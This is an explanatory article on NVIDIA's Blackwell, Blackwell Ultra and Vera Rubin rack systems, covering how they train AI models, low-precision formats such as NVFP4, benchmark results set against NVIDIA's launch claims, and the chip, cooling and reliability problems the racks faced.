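# NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin systems and the growth of AI training compute

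## How a Blackwell rack trains a model

NVIDIA designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which developers train many of the largest AI models. Since 2024 it has sold its leading AI hardware as whole racks, cabinets in which dozens of GPUs work on one problem, and it has promised a new generation every year. Blackwell came first, in March 2024, followed by Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin, which are also in use. NVIDIA plans Rubin Ultra and Feynman next. Each generation lets a developer train a given model faster, or a larger model in the same time. The speedup is hard to judge from NVIDIA's headline figures, which mix number formats and assume conditions that training rarely meets.

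### What a GPU does in training

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, stored in tables called matrices. During training, software feeds the model text in word fragments called tokens, measures the error in its prediction of each next token, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes three matrix multiplications in an ordinary layer. One is in the forward pass, which produces the prediction, and two are in the backward pass, which calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs and on its weights. Each takes one multiply and one add per weight for each token. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the total compute for a run is roughly six times the number of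 parameters times the number of tokens.

The unit of this arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a fractional part. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exaflop is 10^18 FLOP/s.

Speed depends on how many bits hold each number. Developers long trained models in BF16, which uses 16 bits, and many now use FP8, which uses 8. Halving the bits roughly doubles the rate of multiplication and halves the data to store and move, but makes the numbers less precise. The usual 4-bit encoding, FP4, is very coarse, with only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and a plus or minus sign. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, compensates for this by scaling the numbers. Every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, chosen so that the largest number in the block maps to the top of the range, and a further 32-bit factor applies to the whole table.

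*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a set of cores specialised in matrix multiplication, attached to fast memory. This memory, called HBM (high-bandwidth memory), is stacked beside the processor in the same package. If it supplies numbers too slowly, the cores sit idle.

Training also needs far more memory than the weights alone. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its training software, lists the memory needed to train Llama-405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. The weights take about 810 GB in BF16. The gradients (the corrections that the backward pass computes) take 1,620 GB, the optimiser's running records take 4,860 GB, and the intermediate results kept for the backward pass take about 5,575 GB. The total is close to 12.9 TB, so the model has to be split across many GPUs, which constantly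 pass data to one another.

### The B200 and the rack around it

The Blackwell GPU used for training is the B200. Its predecessor, the Hopper-generation H100, used one die (a piece of silicon) of 814 mm², close to the largest area that chipmaking machines can print at once. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s next-gen AI GPU is 4X faster than Hopper* (2024) puts that limit at 858 mm² and notes that the newer manufacturing process probably offered little extra transistor density. NVIDIA therefore put two dies of maximum size in one package and joined them with a 10 TB/s link. Software treats the pair as one GPU. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, compared with the H100's 80 billion.

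Each die has four 24 GB stacks of HBM, which gives each package 192 GB of memory and 8 TB/s of bandwidth. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, puts the usable memory at 186 GB.

*NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), NVIDIA's presentation to the Hot Chips conference, reports that each Blackwell core block does twice as many BF16 or FP8 operations per clock cycle as a Hopper one, and adds FP4 at twice its FP8 rate.

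A GB200 "superchip" combines two B200 GPUs with one Grace, an NVIDIA-designed central processor (CPU). Each compute tray holds two superchips, and a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 18 of these trays, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA calls the rack design Oberon.

NVLink, NVIDIA's fastest connection between GPUs, sets the rack apart from a cabinet of ordinary servers. Each GPU has 18 NVLink ports with a combined 1.8 TB/s, counting both directions. Nine switch trays hold a total of 18 switch chips with 72 ports each, so every GPU has one link to every switch chip and can reach any other GPU through a single switch. The copper wiring is in cartridges at the back of the rack. A group of GPUs joined this way is called an NVLink domain, and the "72" in NVL72 is the number of GPUs in the domain. Hopper servers had domains of eight. In 2024, NVIDIA also announced a configuration that extends NVLink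 across eight racks, or 576 GPUs. In the standard product, NVLink connects only the GPUs within a rack, and InfiniBand or Ethernet connects the racks.

So much hardware in one cabinet needs liquid cooling. A superchip can draw up to 2,700 watts, according to Tom's Hardware, so 36 of them can draw about 97 kW, not counting the switches and network cards. The layout in SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* has four 33 kW power shelves, for a total of 132 kW. Racks this dense have had problems with overheating and faults.

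A GPU can send 900 GB/s over NVLink to other GPUs in its domain. Outside the domain, it can send 50 GB/s, an 18th as much, over a 400-gigabit network card, which SemiAnalysis assumes is usual in a B200 server. NVIDIA announced 800-gigabit networking alongside the racks. One such link per GPU would raise the speed outside the domain to 100 GB/s, a ninth of NVLink's.

### One training step

Mixture-of-experts models gain the most from a large domain. Many of their layers contain a large number of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that NVIDIA uses as a test case, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion to process each token. It needs as much memory as a huge model but only as much arithmetic as a modest one, so the GPUs have little computation to do while data moves between them.

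The Megatron Core engineers trained this model on 256 GB200 GPUs. They split its 61 main layers into blocks of about four and divided the blocks among four groups of 64 GPUs. Each group fits within one rack's NVLink domain. For each layer assigned to its group, a GPU holds four of the 256 experts and a full copy of the attention weights, which relate tokens to one another. One training step covers 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 34 million tokens. Each GPU works on one sequence at a time.

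A single GPU computes attention for each sequence. The router then picks eight experts for each token, and the GPU sends copies of the token to the GPUs that hold those experts (the "dispatch"). Those GPUs run their experts and send the results back (the "combine"). The dispatch and combine happen in every expert layer. After about four layers, the GPU sends its results over the slower network to a partner GPU in another group. The backward pass repeats these steps in reverse. When all the sequences have finished both passes, GPUs with copies of the same weights average their gradients, and the optimiser updates the weights.

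This layout keeps most of the traffic inside the domain. Each token travels as a list of 7,168 numbers. By the report's formula, each GPU sends about 230 million numbers in one dispatch, or about 460 MB at 16 bits each. The hand-over between groups is only about 59 MB. Across four layers, a GPU sends roughly 60 times as much data inside the domain as out of it. Larger runs add copies of the whole arrangement, which must average their gradients over the network, but only once per step. This averaging requires about 11 GB of traffic per GPU, which takes less than a second in a step that lasts about half a minute.

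At full NVLink speed 460 MB takes about 0.5 milliseconds; at 50 GB/s it takes over 9. NVIDIA's timings of a standard exchange routine among 64 GPUs come out close to that, at 0.9 milliseconds on GB200 and 9.2 on H100. With a better routine, which sends less duplicate data between servers, the dispatch times were:

| GPUs sharing the experts | GB200 (ms) | H100 (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
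| 16 | 0.58 | 1.49 |
| 32 | 0.61 | 3.06 |
| 64 | 0.68 | 4.63 |

With eight GPUs, both machines communicate entirely over NVLink, and the GB200 is 1.7 times faster because its links are faster. With 64 GPUs, it is nearly seven times faster, mostly because its NVLink domain is larger.

Smaller domains can also train these models. On the H100, expert traffic for DeepSeek-V3 would take nearly half of each step with the standard routine. NVIDIA's engineers ran the exchanges for one batch during the computation for another, which cut the share of each step spent on communication alone to below 5%. This overlap needs extra memory, and setting aside cores for communication made the matrix multiplications about 20% less efficient. On GB200 the engineers did without the overlap, and the bottleneck moved to the CPUs, which could not issue instructions fast enough to keep the GPUs busy. Dense models,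 which use every parameter for every token, have less to gain from the larger domain, because their computation grows with their size and communication takes a smaller share of each step.

### Reading the specifications

At launch, NVIDIA (2024) gave the rack's AI performance as 1.4 exaflops. This figure applies to FP4 with sparsity, a mode in which the hardware skips half of the values on the assumption that they are zero. Ordinary training does not meet this condition, so the relevant speed is the dense one, which counts every operation.

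NVIDIA's product page gives both sparse and dense speeds for FP4, 1,440 and 720 petaflops, but only one speed each for FP8 (720) and BF16 (360). The breakdown by Tom's Hardware confirms that these are also sparse speeds, so halving them and dividing by 72 gives the dense speed per GPU. The H100 column is derived from the same article's finding that a GB200's GPU has 2.5 times the H100's peak speed in every format they share.

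| Format | Rack, sparse (petaflops) | Rack, dense | Per GPU, dense | H100, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 1,440 | 720 | 10 | none |
| FP8 | 720 | 360 | 5 | 2 |
| BF16 | 360 | 180 | 2.5 | 1 |

For a developer who trains in BF16, the 1.4-exaflop rack therefore runs at 0.18 exaflops. The figure of 720 petaflops is also ambiguous, since it is both the rack's dense FP4 speed and its sparse FP8 speed. Tirumala and Wong list "Training 720 PFLOPs" for the rack without naming a format, but Tom's Hardware's figures for the same trays show that they meant FP8 with sparsity.

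A real training run achieves only part of even the dense peak, and that share is called utilisation. In 256-GPU runs of DeepSeek-V3, for example, each GPU sustained 857 teraflops (0.857 petaflops) in BF16, or 34% of peak, and 1,048 in FP8, or 21%. FP8 doubles the peak speed but made training only 22% faster, because matrix multiplication takes up less than half of this model's running time. At the FP8 rate, a full rack would sustain about 75 petaflops, a twentieth of the advertised figure. These runs forced the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, which real training does not guarantee.

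In 2024, NVIDIA presented the 4-bit arithmetic in the FP4 row as a feature for inference, the running of finished models, and it was unclear whether it would also work for training. NVIDIA has since trained models with it. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for a matching model trained in FP8, and did slightly worse at coding. Training broke down when every eligible layer used 4 bits, so the researchers kept about 15% of these layers in higher precision, most of them near the end of the network. They also rounded gradients up or down at random so that rounding errors would cancel on average.

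In 2026 NVIDIA used much the same recipe for a far larger model, with 550 billion parameters (55 billion active per token) and 20 trillion tokens, about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. To check for loss of accuracy, NVIDIA branched off from the run at three points and continued in BF16. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the difference in training error averaged less than 0.4%. The run became unstable at one stage, but switching to BF16 did not fix it, which suggests the 4-bit format was not the cause. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compares recipes on models of up to 30 billion parameters, also found that some layers must stay in higher precision. FP4 training therefore works, but much of the computation still runs at the slower rates, so the tenfold petaflops in the top row overstate the gain in training speed.

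### The launch claims

NVIDIA's two best-known claims for the rack were projections that it would run large language models up to 30 times faster than the same number of H100s and train them four times faster.

The claimed thirtyfold gain applies to inference, not training, under one demanding set of conditions: a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, a prompt of 32,768 tokens, and a new token for each user every 50 milliseconds. It also compares FP4 on the new machine with FP8 on the old one, which alone accounts for a factor of five, based on the table above. Much of the rest comes from the workload. To meet the 50-millisecond deadline, the Hopper servers have to split the model across their slow network, which sharply reduces their output per GPU. For GPT-3, an older dense model with 175 billion parameters, Tirumala and Wong's slides show a gain of about sixfold.

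The claim of a fourfold gain in training speed has a fairer basis. NVIDIA compared 4,096 eight-GPU H100 servers with 456 Blackwell racks, about 32,800 GPUs on each side, on the same 1.8-trillion-parameter model. (In an NVIDIA technical post, "32k GB200 NVL72" means 32,000 GPUs, not racks.) NVIDIA credits the gain to FP8 and the faster links. Since the FP8 peak rose by a factor of 2.5, a fourfold gain also requires utilisation to rise by 60%. Comparing equal numbers of GPUs favours Blackwell, because one B200 contains two dies and may draw 1,200 watts in the rack, against the H100's 700. Peak FP8 speed per watt of GPU power therefore rose by a factor of only about 1.5. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* warned that the comparison is less simple than NVIDIA suggests, and measured training speeds are now a better guide than NVIDIA's projection.

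Many data centres cannot supply over 100 kW to a cabinet or pipe liquid into it. NVIDIA sells them the HGX B200, a board with eight B200s in one NVLink domain, for servers with conventional x86 processors. Each GPU runs at 1,000 watts and is about 10% slower than those in the rack. NVIDIA's own server with this board, the DGX B200, is air-cooled. NVIDIA claimed that it had up to three times the training speed and 15 times the inference speed of the previous generation, while the rack had up to four times the training speed and 30 times the inference speed. If the test conditions were alike, the rack's larger NVLink domain and slightly faster GPUs double the speed of inference but increase the speed of training by only about a third.

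## What Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin change for training

NVIDIA has since released two more racks in the same Oberon design. The GB300 NVL72 uses a revised GPU called Blackwell Ultra, which raises peak speed only in FP4. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has a new GPU, a new CPU and new NVLink switches. It is much faster in FP4 and FP8 but only modestly faster in BF16, so the benefit to a developer depends largely on how low a precision a training run can use.

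### Blackwell Ultra

Blackwell Ultra performs 15 petaflops of dense FP4 per GPU, 50% more than the B200. Its sparse FP4 speed is still 20 petaflops, and its FP8 and BF16 speeds are also unchanged. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists FP4 as twice as fast as FP8 on GB200 and three times as fast on GB300.

To achieve this, NVIDIA replaced many of the units for 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), which scientific simulations need, with 4-bit and 6-bit units, according to *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025). Training a language model requires very little FP64. One place where NVIDIA's software still used it was the router in mixture-of-experts models. In 2026 engineers merged some of the router's routines and moved them to 32 bits, and NVIDIA reports that the routines then ran five times faster.

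Memory grew by half, to 288 GB, because each HBM stack now has 12 layers of memory chips instead of eight. Bandwidth stayed at 8 TB/s. With more capacity, developers can split a model across fewer GPUs, or store intermediate results instead of computing them twice. NVIDIA describes one fine-tuning test in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model now fits on a single GPU.

Blackwell Ultra also doubles the speed of softmax, a bottleneck in attention. Softmax requires many exponentials, which are calculated by a separate unit from the one that multiplies matrices. Patel and colleagues estimate that on Hopper in FP8, softmax took as many clock cycles as the matrix multiplications in attention, so faster matrix units alone would have sped up only half of the work. Doubling the softmax rate made attention up to 1.3 times faster in NVIDIA's benchmark runs.

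The Blackwell Ultra GPU needs more power than the GPU in a GB200 rack, which uses 1,200 watts. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) gives a range of 1,000 to 1,400 watts for the Blackwell family, and Blackwell Ultra is at the top of that range.

### Vera Rubin NVL72

A Vera Rubin rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the same numbers of GPUs and CPUs as its predecessors. For most of 2025 NVIDIA called it the NVL144, because in March of that year the company had decided to count dies instead of packages, and each Rubin package has two large dies. NVIDIA went back to counting packages in late December, shortly before presenting the product in detail in January 2026. Articles from 2025 about the "NVL144" describe the same 72-GPU machine.

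The two main dies are again close to the maximum printable size, but they are now made on a 3-nanometre process. NVIDIA moved the circuits that link to other chips onto separate small dies, which leaves more room for arithmetic. The package has 336 billion transistors, 60% more than the B200.

NVIDIA rates the GPU at 35 petaflops in dense FP4, 3.5 times the B200's speed. Chu and colleagues attribute the increase to three changes that multiply to 3.5: the GPU has 224 cores instead of 160 (1.4 times as many), the matrix unit in each core is twice as wide, and the clock runs at 2.38 GHz instead of 1.90 GHz (1.25 times as fast).

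FP8 speed rises by the same factor, to 17.5 petaflops. In BF16 the matrix units are no wider than before, so the speedup comes only from more cores and a faster clock. Together these would give 1.75 times the B200's speed, or about 4.4 petaflops, but NVIDIA's table lists 4, which is 1.6 times the B200's speed. Rounding or a lower clock speed in BF16 could explain the difference.

NVIDIA's headline figure is higher still, at 50 petaflops per GPU, or 3.6 exaflops per rack. Patel and colleagues took it for a dense speed when NVIDIA first announced it, but the current table marks it as a sparse speed for inference. On earlier GPUs, the sparse mode required two of every four values to be zero. Developers had to delete values that the model needed, and few of them used the mode. Rubin has circuits that detect zeros already present in the data and skip them, which leaves the other values intact.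 Its speed therefore depends on the data. With no zeros, the GPU runs at 35 petaflops, which is the speed NVIDIA lists for training. To reach 50, it would have to skip about 30% of the operations, even if skipping one saved all the time it takes. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the feature will work well, and think the number could be "purely marketing".

Data movement has improved less than arithmetic. At launch, NVIDIA promised 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth per Rubin GPU and 3.6 TB/s over NVLink, double the GB200's NVLink speed. Its product page now lists 19.2 and 3 TB/s. NVIDIA made the change in September 2026 without announcing it, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). Chu and colleagues had predicted part of the cut in February, expecting early shipments to reach about 20 TB/s of memory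 bandwidth. NVIDIA had originally planned for 13 TB/s and raised the target to catch up with AMD's MI450. The higher target required memory much faster than the industry standard, which suppliers were struggling to make.

With the revised figures, Rubin has 2.4 times the B200's memory bandwidth and 1.7 times its NVLink speed, but 3.5 times its FP4 speed. To keep its cores busy in FP4, Rubin has to perform about 1,800 operations for every byte it reads from memory. The B200 needs 1,250, and Blackwell Ultra nearly 1,900.

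The network between racks has gained more. Each Rubin GPU has two 800-gigabit network cards, which together can send 200 GB/s. NVLink can send 1,500 GB/s, so traffic that leaves the rack slows down by a factor of 7.5, compared with 9 or 18 for Blackwell. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* notes that the rack's listed network bandwidth rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s when NVIDIA lowered the other figures. The increase equals one more 800-gigabit card in each of the 18 trays, so NVIDIA may simply have started to count the card that connects each tray to the rest of the data centre.

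### Speed per watt

Rubin's power limit is 2,300 watts per GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* describes this as a 500-watt increase over the earlier plan, intended to keep large customers from moving to AMD. NVIDIA offers default settings of 1,800 and 2,300 watts, and operators can choose others below the maximum.

The table compares the three generations. Its last three rows show peak dense speed divided by the GPU's maximum power, which excludes CPUs, switches and cooling.

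| Per GPU | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP4 (petaflops) | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Dense FP8 (petaflops) | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Dense BF16 (petaflops) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| HBM (GB) | 192 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |
| NVLink, both directions (TB/s) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 1,200 | 1,400 | 2,300 |
| FP4 teraflops per watt | 8.3 | 10.7 | 15.2 |
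| FP8 teraflops per watt | 4.2 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| BF16 teraflops per watt | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

In BF16, Rubin at full power is 1.6 times as fast as GB200 but uses 1.9 times the chip power, so it does about 17% less arithmetic per watt. In FP8, it does 83% more per watt than GB200.

The 1,800-watt setting is more efficient than the 2,300-watt one. Chu and colleagues estimate that going from 1,800 to 2,300 watts raises the whole rack's power draw by 20% and its performance by much less. If peak speed follows the same pattern, a GPU at 1,800 watts keeps at least 83% of its peak speed at 2,300 watts. That gives 1.9 to 2.2 teraflops per watt in BF16, roughly the same as GB200, and 8.1 to 9.7 in FP8, about twice GB200's figure.

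Most of the improvement therefore comes from using fewer bits. A B200's peak speed is twice as high in FP8 as in BF16, and four times as high in FP4. On Rubin, the same ratios are 4.4 and 8.75.

### Training in 4 bits

Many developers already train in FP8, so they can use that part of the gain now. Training in FP4 is harder because of outliers. The largest number in an NVFP4 block sets the scale for the other 15, so one extreme value can make most of the others round to zero. If the largest is 600, the scaling factor is 100 and the smallest non-zero value the block can hold is 50, so anything below 25 rounds to zero.

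NVIDIA's recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reduces this problem with a random Hadamard transform. The software flips some signs at random in each group of 16 numbers, then replaces the numbers with sums and differences of them, which spreads any outlier over the whole group. It transforms both matrices before multiplying them, and the two transforms cancel in the product. The researchers use the transform only when computing the corrections to the weights, since it brought no measurable benefit elsewhere in their smaller tests.

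The forward pass groups weights along rows and the backward pass groups them along columns, so the same weight could round to two different values. The corrections would then apply to a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. Scaling the weights in 16-by-16 blocks gives both passes the same rounded values.

The paper's 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 run kept the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks in BF16. It also used higher precision for the attention arithmetic and the optimiser's records. Its prediction error on held-out text stayed within 1% of the matching FP8 run's for most of training, but the gap widened to slightly above 1.5% towards the end, when adjustments to the weights become steadily smaller. The NVFP4 model averaged 86.9 on mathematics tests, compared with 86.2 for the FP8 model, but scored 56.7 on coding, compared with 59.5. The researchers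 suspect that noise in the coding tests explains part of the lower coding score. They also found that switching to BF16 for the last stage of training narrows the gap in prediction error.

To test which techniques the recipe needs, the researchers went back to a copy of the model saved at 3.43 trillion tokens and removed one technique at a time. Each removal increased the error. They also compared the recipe's 4-bit format with MXFP4, an industry standard with blocks of 32 numbers and coarser scaling factors. On an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to reach the same error. The experiments were not designed to measure training speed.

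*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, by researchers at NVIDIA, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat, shows more clearly how 4-bit training fails. They trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on a trillion tokens each. With the last 15% of the layers in BF16, their best recipe finished with a training error less than 1.2% above that of a BF16 run for the dense model, and less than 0.81% above for the mixture-of-experts model. With every eligible layer in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter run diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, meaning that its error rose instead of falling. In earlier experiments with small models and short runs, a close variant of the recipe had worked without any high-precision layers.

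Short tests also misled the researchers about which recipe was best, because weaker recipes often looked better at first and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. A developer can use a short run to rule out a recipe that fails immediately, but not to show that a recipe won't fail in a longer one.

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) tested a further correction for outliers on models of 340 million to 7 billion parameters. In its comparison, the correction reduced the gap to BF16 from 0.94% with NVIDIA's recipe to 0.59%. Both gaps are small, and the gap in NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron run was under 0.4%. That single run is the main evidence for FP4 at large scale.

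Keeping some layers in BF16 reduces the gain from FP4 more on Rubin than on Blackwell, because the difference in speed between BF16 and FP4 is wider. Suppose that 15% of the matrix arithmetic runs in BF16 and the rest in FP4. A B200 would then average 6.9 petaflops at peak, well above its FP8 speed of 5. A Rubin GPU would average about 16, slightly less than the 17.5 it reaches in FP8 alone, so switching to FP4 would gain nothing. If the sensitive layers can run in FP8, which NVIDIA's paper also allows, the Rubin average rises to about 30.

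### Benchmark results and the claim of a quarter of the GPUs

The best public measurements of training speed come from MLPerf Training, a benchmark suite run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Each benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a particular model to a set accuracy. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) describes them as peer-reviewed tests of the full system, including software. The results are stronger evidence than projections, although manufacturers tune their entries carefully and the large runs last only minutes, too short to show much about breakdowns.

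The November 2025 round included the first entries trained in FP4. NVIDIA used NVFP4 for every language model and switched to FP8 for the last few steps to recover accuracy. On Llama 3.1 405B, 2,560 Blackwell GPUs finished in 18.79 minutes, three times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs. NVIDIA calculates that each Blackwell GPU did 42% more work than in the previous round a few months earlier. Both rounds used the same hardware generation, so the improvement came from FP4 and better software.

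According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, GB300 systems trained up to 1.6 times faster than GB200 systems of the same size in the June 2026 round. That is more than the 1.5-fold increase in FP4 speed can explain. NVIDIA credits the higher power limit and the larger memory, which avoids repeated computation and some communication. Software improvements also raised the sustained speed of a GB300 GPU on DeepSeek-V3 over three months, from 1,298 to 1,648 teraflops, or 33% of its FP8 peak.

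Rubin first appeared in the round of 16 November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes, 1.94 times faster than the 8.03 minutes taken by 1,024 GB300 GPUs. On the other six benchmarks, which used 64 to 128 GPUs, Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. All of these gains are smaller than the increase in peak speed from GB300 to Rubin, which is 2.3-fold in FP4 and 3.5-fold in FP8.

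Such comparisons need equal GPU counts because systems lose efficiency as they grow. In June, 8,192 Blackwell GPUs had trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes, though NVIDIA's pages are inconsistent about whether they were GB200s or GB300s. That run used eight times as many GPUs as the 1,024-GPU GB300 run in November but was only four times as fast. Rubin lost very little efficiency over a smaller range. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut the time from 16 minutes to about four. The largest runs in that round used 10,240 GPUs, all Blackwell.

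NVIDIA's main claim about Rubin for training is that it needs a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 to train mixture-of-experts models. NVIDIA labels this a projection, and it assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. An NVIDIA datasheet distributed by the hardware supplier PNY gives the same ratio for training DeepSeek-R1 on 15 trillion tokens with eight-GPU servers. NVIDIA has since lowered the listed memory bandwidth of the eight-GPU Rubin server by 26%.

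No published MLPerf result compares Rubin with GB200 in the same round, but multiplying the gains from GB200 to GB300 and from GB300 to Rubin gives an estimate. If GB300 is 1.6 times as fast as GB200 and Rubin is 1.94 times as fast as GB300, Rubin is 3.1 times as fast as GB200 and needs about a third of the GPUs. This estimate is generous because 1.6 was the best GB300 result on any benchmark. For the other six models, the same method gives 2.2 to 2.6 times at most.

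A fourfold gain is still possible, but Rubin's peak FP8 and FP4 speeds are both 3.5 times those of GB200, so utilisation would have to rise by about 14%. Rubin's software is new and will probably improve, as GB300's did. The model in NVIDIA's projection is also about 15 times as large as DeepSeek-V3, and nobody has published a measurement near that size.

Rubin reduces power use by less than it reduces the number of GPUs needed. Its maximum power is 1.64 times that of GB300, so at full power its 1.94-fold speedup on DeepSeek-V3 gives 18% more training per watt of chip power. If the Rubin GPUs ran at 1,800 watts, the gain was about 50%. At full power, Rubin would have been slightly less efficient than GB300 on the benchmarks where it was 1.4 to 1.6 times faster.

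## Production, cooling and reliability problems

Delays and repeated breakdowns limited how much developers could benefit from Blackwell's peak speed. A chip flaw held up production in 2024, and faults in the 72-GPU rack slowed installation into 2025. As of August 2025, nobody had completed a very large training run on these racks. Vera Rubin has had an easier start, but analysts report serious problems with its successor, Rubin Ultra.

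### The flaw in the Blackwell chip

In early August 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that a design flaw would delay Blackwell's delivery to customers by at least three months. NVIDIA replied that production was on track to ramp up in the second half of the year. On 28 August, NVIDIA confirmed in its quarterly results that it had changed the GPU's mask to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. Masks are the stencils through which a chipmaking machine projects each layer of circuitry onto the silicon. A corrected mask cannot repair chips already past that stage, so the factory has to process new wafers, which takes months.

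SemiAnalysis linked the flaw to how the package joins the two dies. The dies exchange data through small silicon bridges set into a thin layer beneath them. These parts expand by different amounts as they heat up, so the package can warp and connections can fail. Citing industry rumours, SemiAnalysis said the fix involved the top layers of wiring in the die and the solder bumps underneath it.

In October 2024, Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, said that the chip worked but the flaw had kept yields low. He said this was "100% Nvidia's fault" and not that of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips. In February 2025, he said the flaw had delayed Blackwell by a couple of months. Blackwell sales still reached $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025.

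### Heat, leaks and connection faults in the rack

Blackwell's rack design caused more trouble than the chip itself. In November 2024, The Information reported that Blackwell GPUs were overheating in 72-GPU racks and that NVIDIA had asked its suppliers to change the rack's design several times. NVIDIA told Reuters that such engineering iterations were "normal and expected".

Much of the rack was new to the companies that built and installed it. Each of the 27 compute and switch trays needs an inlet and an outlet for liquid coolant, so the rack has at least 54 couplings that can leak. The NVLink wiring adds about 5,000 copper cables.

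In January 2025, The Information reported that the first racks to ship still overheated and had faults in the connections between chips. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of Blackwell racks, and all four had cut some orders. Some customers planned to wait for a later version, and others planned to buy Hopper GPUs instead. Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwell GPUs at a site in Phoenix for OpenAI, but OpenAI asked for Hopper GPUs when the delays emerged.

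The Financial Times reported that by May 2025 the main suppliers, including Foxconn, Dell and Wistron, had solved enough of these problems to ship racks in volume. This was about half a year after the first reports of overheating. The newspaper said the causes of the delay included overheating, leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips, and that suppliers had added more tests before shipment. NVIDIA also dropped a planned new circuit board for the GB300 and kept the GB200's, which suppliers already knew how to build.

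NVIDIA's sales figures barely show this delay, partly because they include eight-GPU servers, which have no cable backplane. Its production figures show the recovery better. In August 2025 the company said it was making about 1,000 racks a week.

### Training on the racks

A rack that passes its factory tests can still fail in use. One failure usually stops an entire training run, because all the GPUs work through each step together. Engineers then swap in a spare and restart from the last saved copy of the model. As a baseline for Hopper, Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Meta still kept the run productive more than 90% of the time.

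The weak point of the GB200 rack was the copper backplane that carries NVLink. In August 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that the backplane was still unreliable after extensive burn-in, a period of heavy use meant to expose weak parts before training starts. Operators also complained that NVIDIA's tools for tracing backplane faults were poor. SemiAnalysis urged NVIDIA to improve the tools and to make manufacturers pass stricter tests before handing racks over.

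The large NVLink domain makes such faults more disruptive. When a GPU fails in an H100 server, engineers can replace that eight-GPU server. On a GB200 rack, a model's experts may be spread over 64 GPUs that all depend on the same backplane. The Megatron Core engineers used 64 of the 72 GPUs for DeepSeek-V3. This leaves two compute trays, a ninth of the rack's capacity, unused, and they could serve as spares.

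SemiAnalysis tested whether the GB200's speed makes up for its downtime. Its H100 results came from running NVIDIA's benchmark scripts on up to 2,304 GPUs in NVIDIA's cluster, so they reflect the performance of well-tuned machines. For the GB200, it used two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek's 670-billion-parameter model and the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4.

With networking and storage, a GB200 rack cost a large cloud company about $3.9 million, or $54,000 per GPU. An H100 server cost about $250,000, or $31,000 per GPU. After adding electricity and other running costs, SemiAnalysis put the GB200's total cost per GPU at 1.6 times the H100's, so it has to do at least 1.6 times as much useful work to be as cost-effective. If it is twice as fast while running, it must run for at least 80% as many hours as the H100 to break even. At the fourfold speed NVIDIA projected, it would need to run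 for only 40% as many hours.

New hardware also starts with immature software. In SemiAnalysis' tests of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on 128 H100s, software changes alone raised BF16 utilisation from 34% to 54% during 2024. The firm expected GB200 software to improve considerably by the end of 2025, and judged its progress only slightly slower than that of earlier generations. In August 2025, however, even the most advanced developers could not yet carry out their largest training runs on GB200 racks, and were completing them only on the H100, the closely related H200 and Google's TPU chips.

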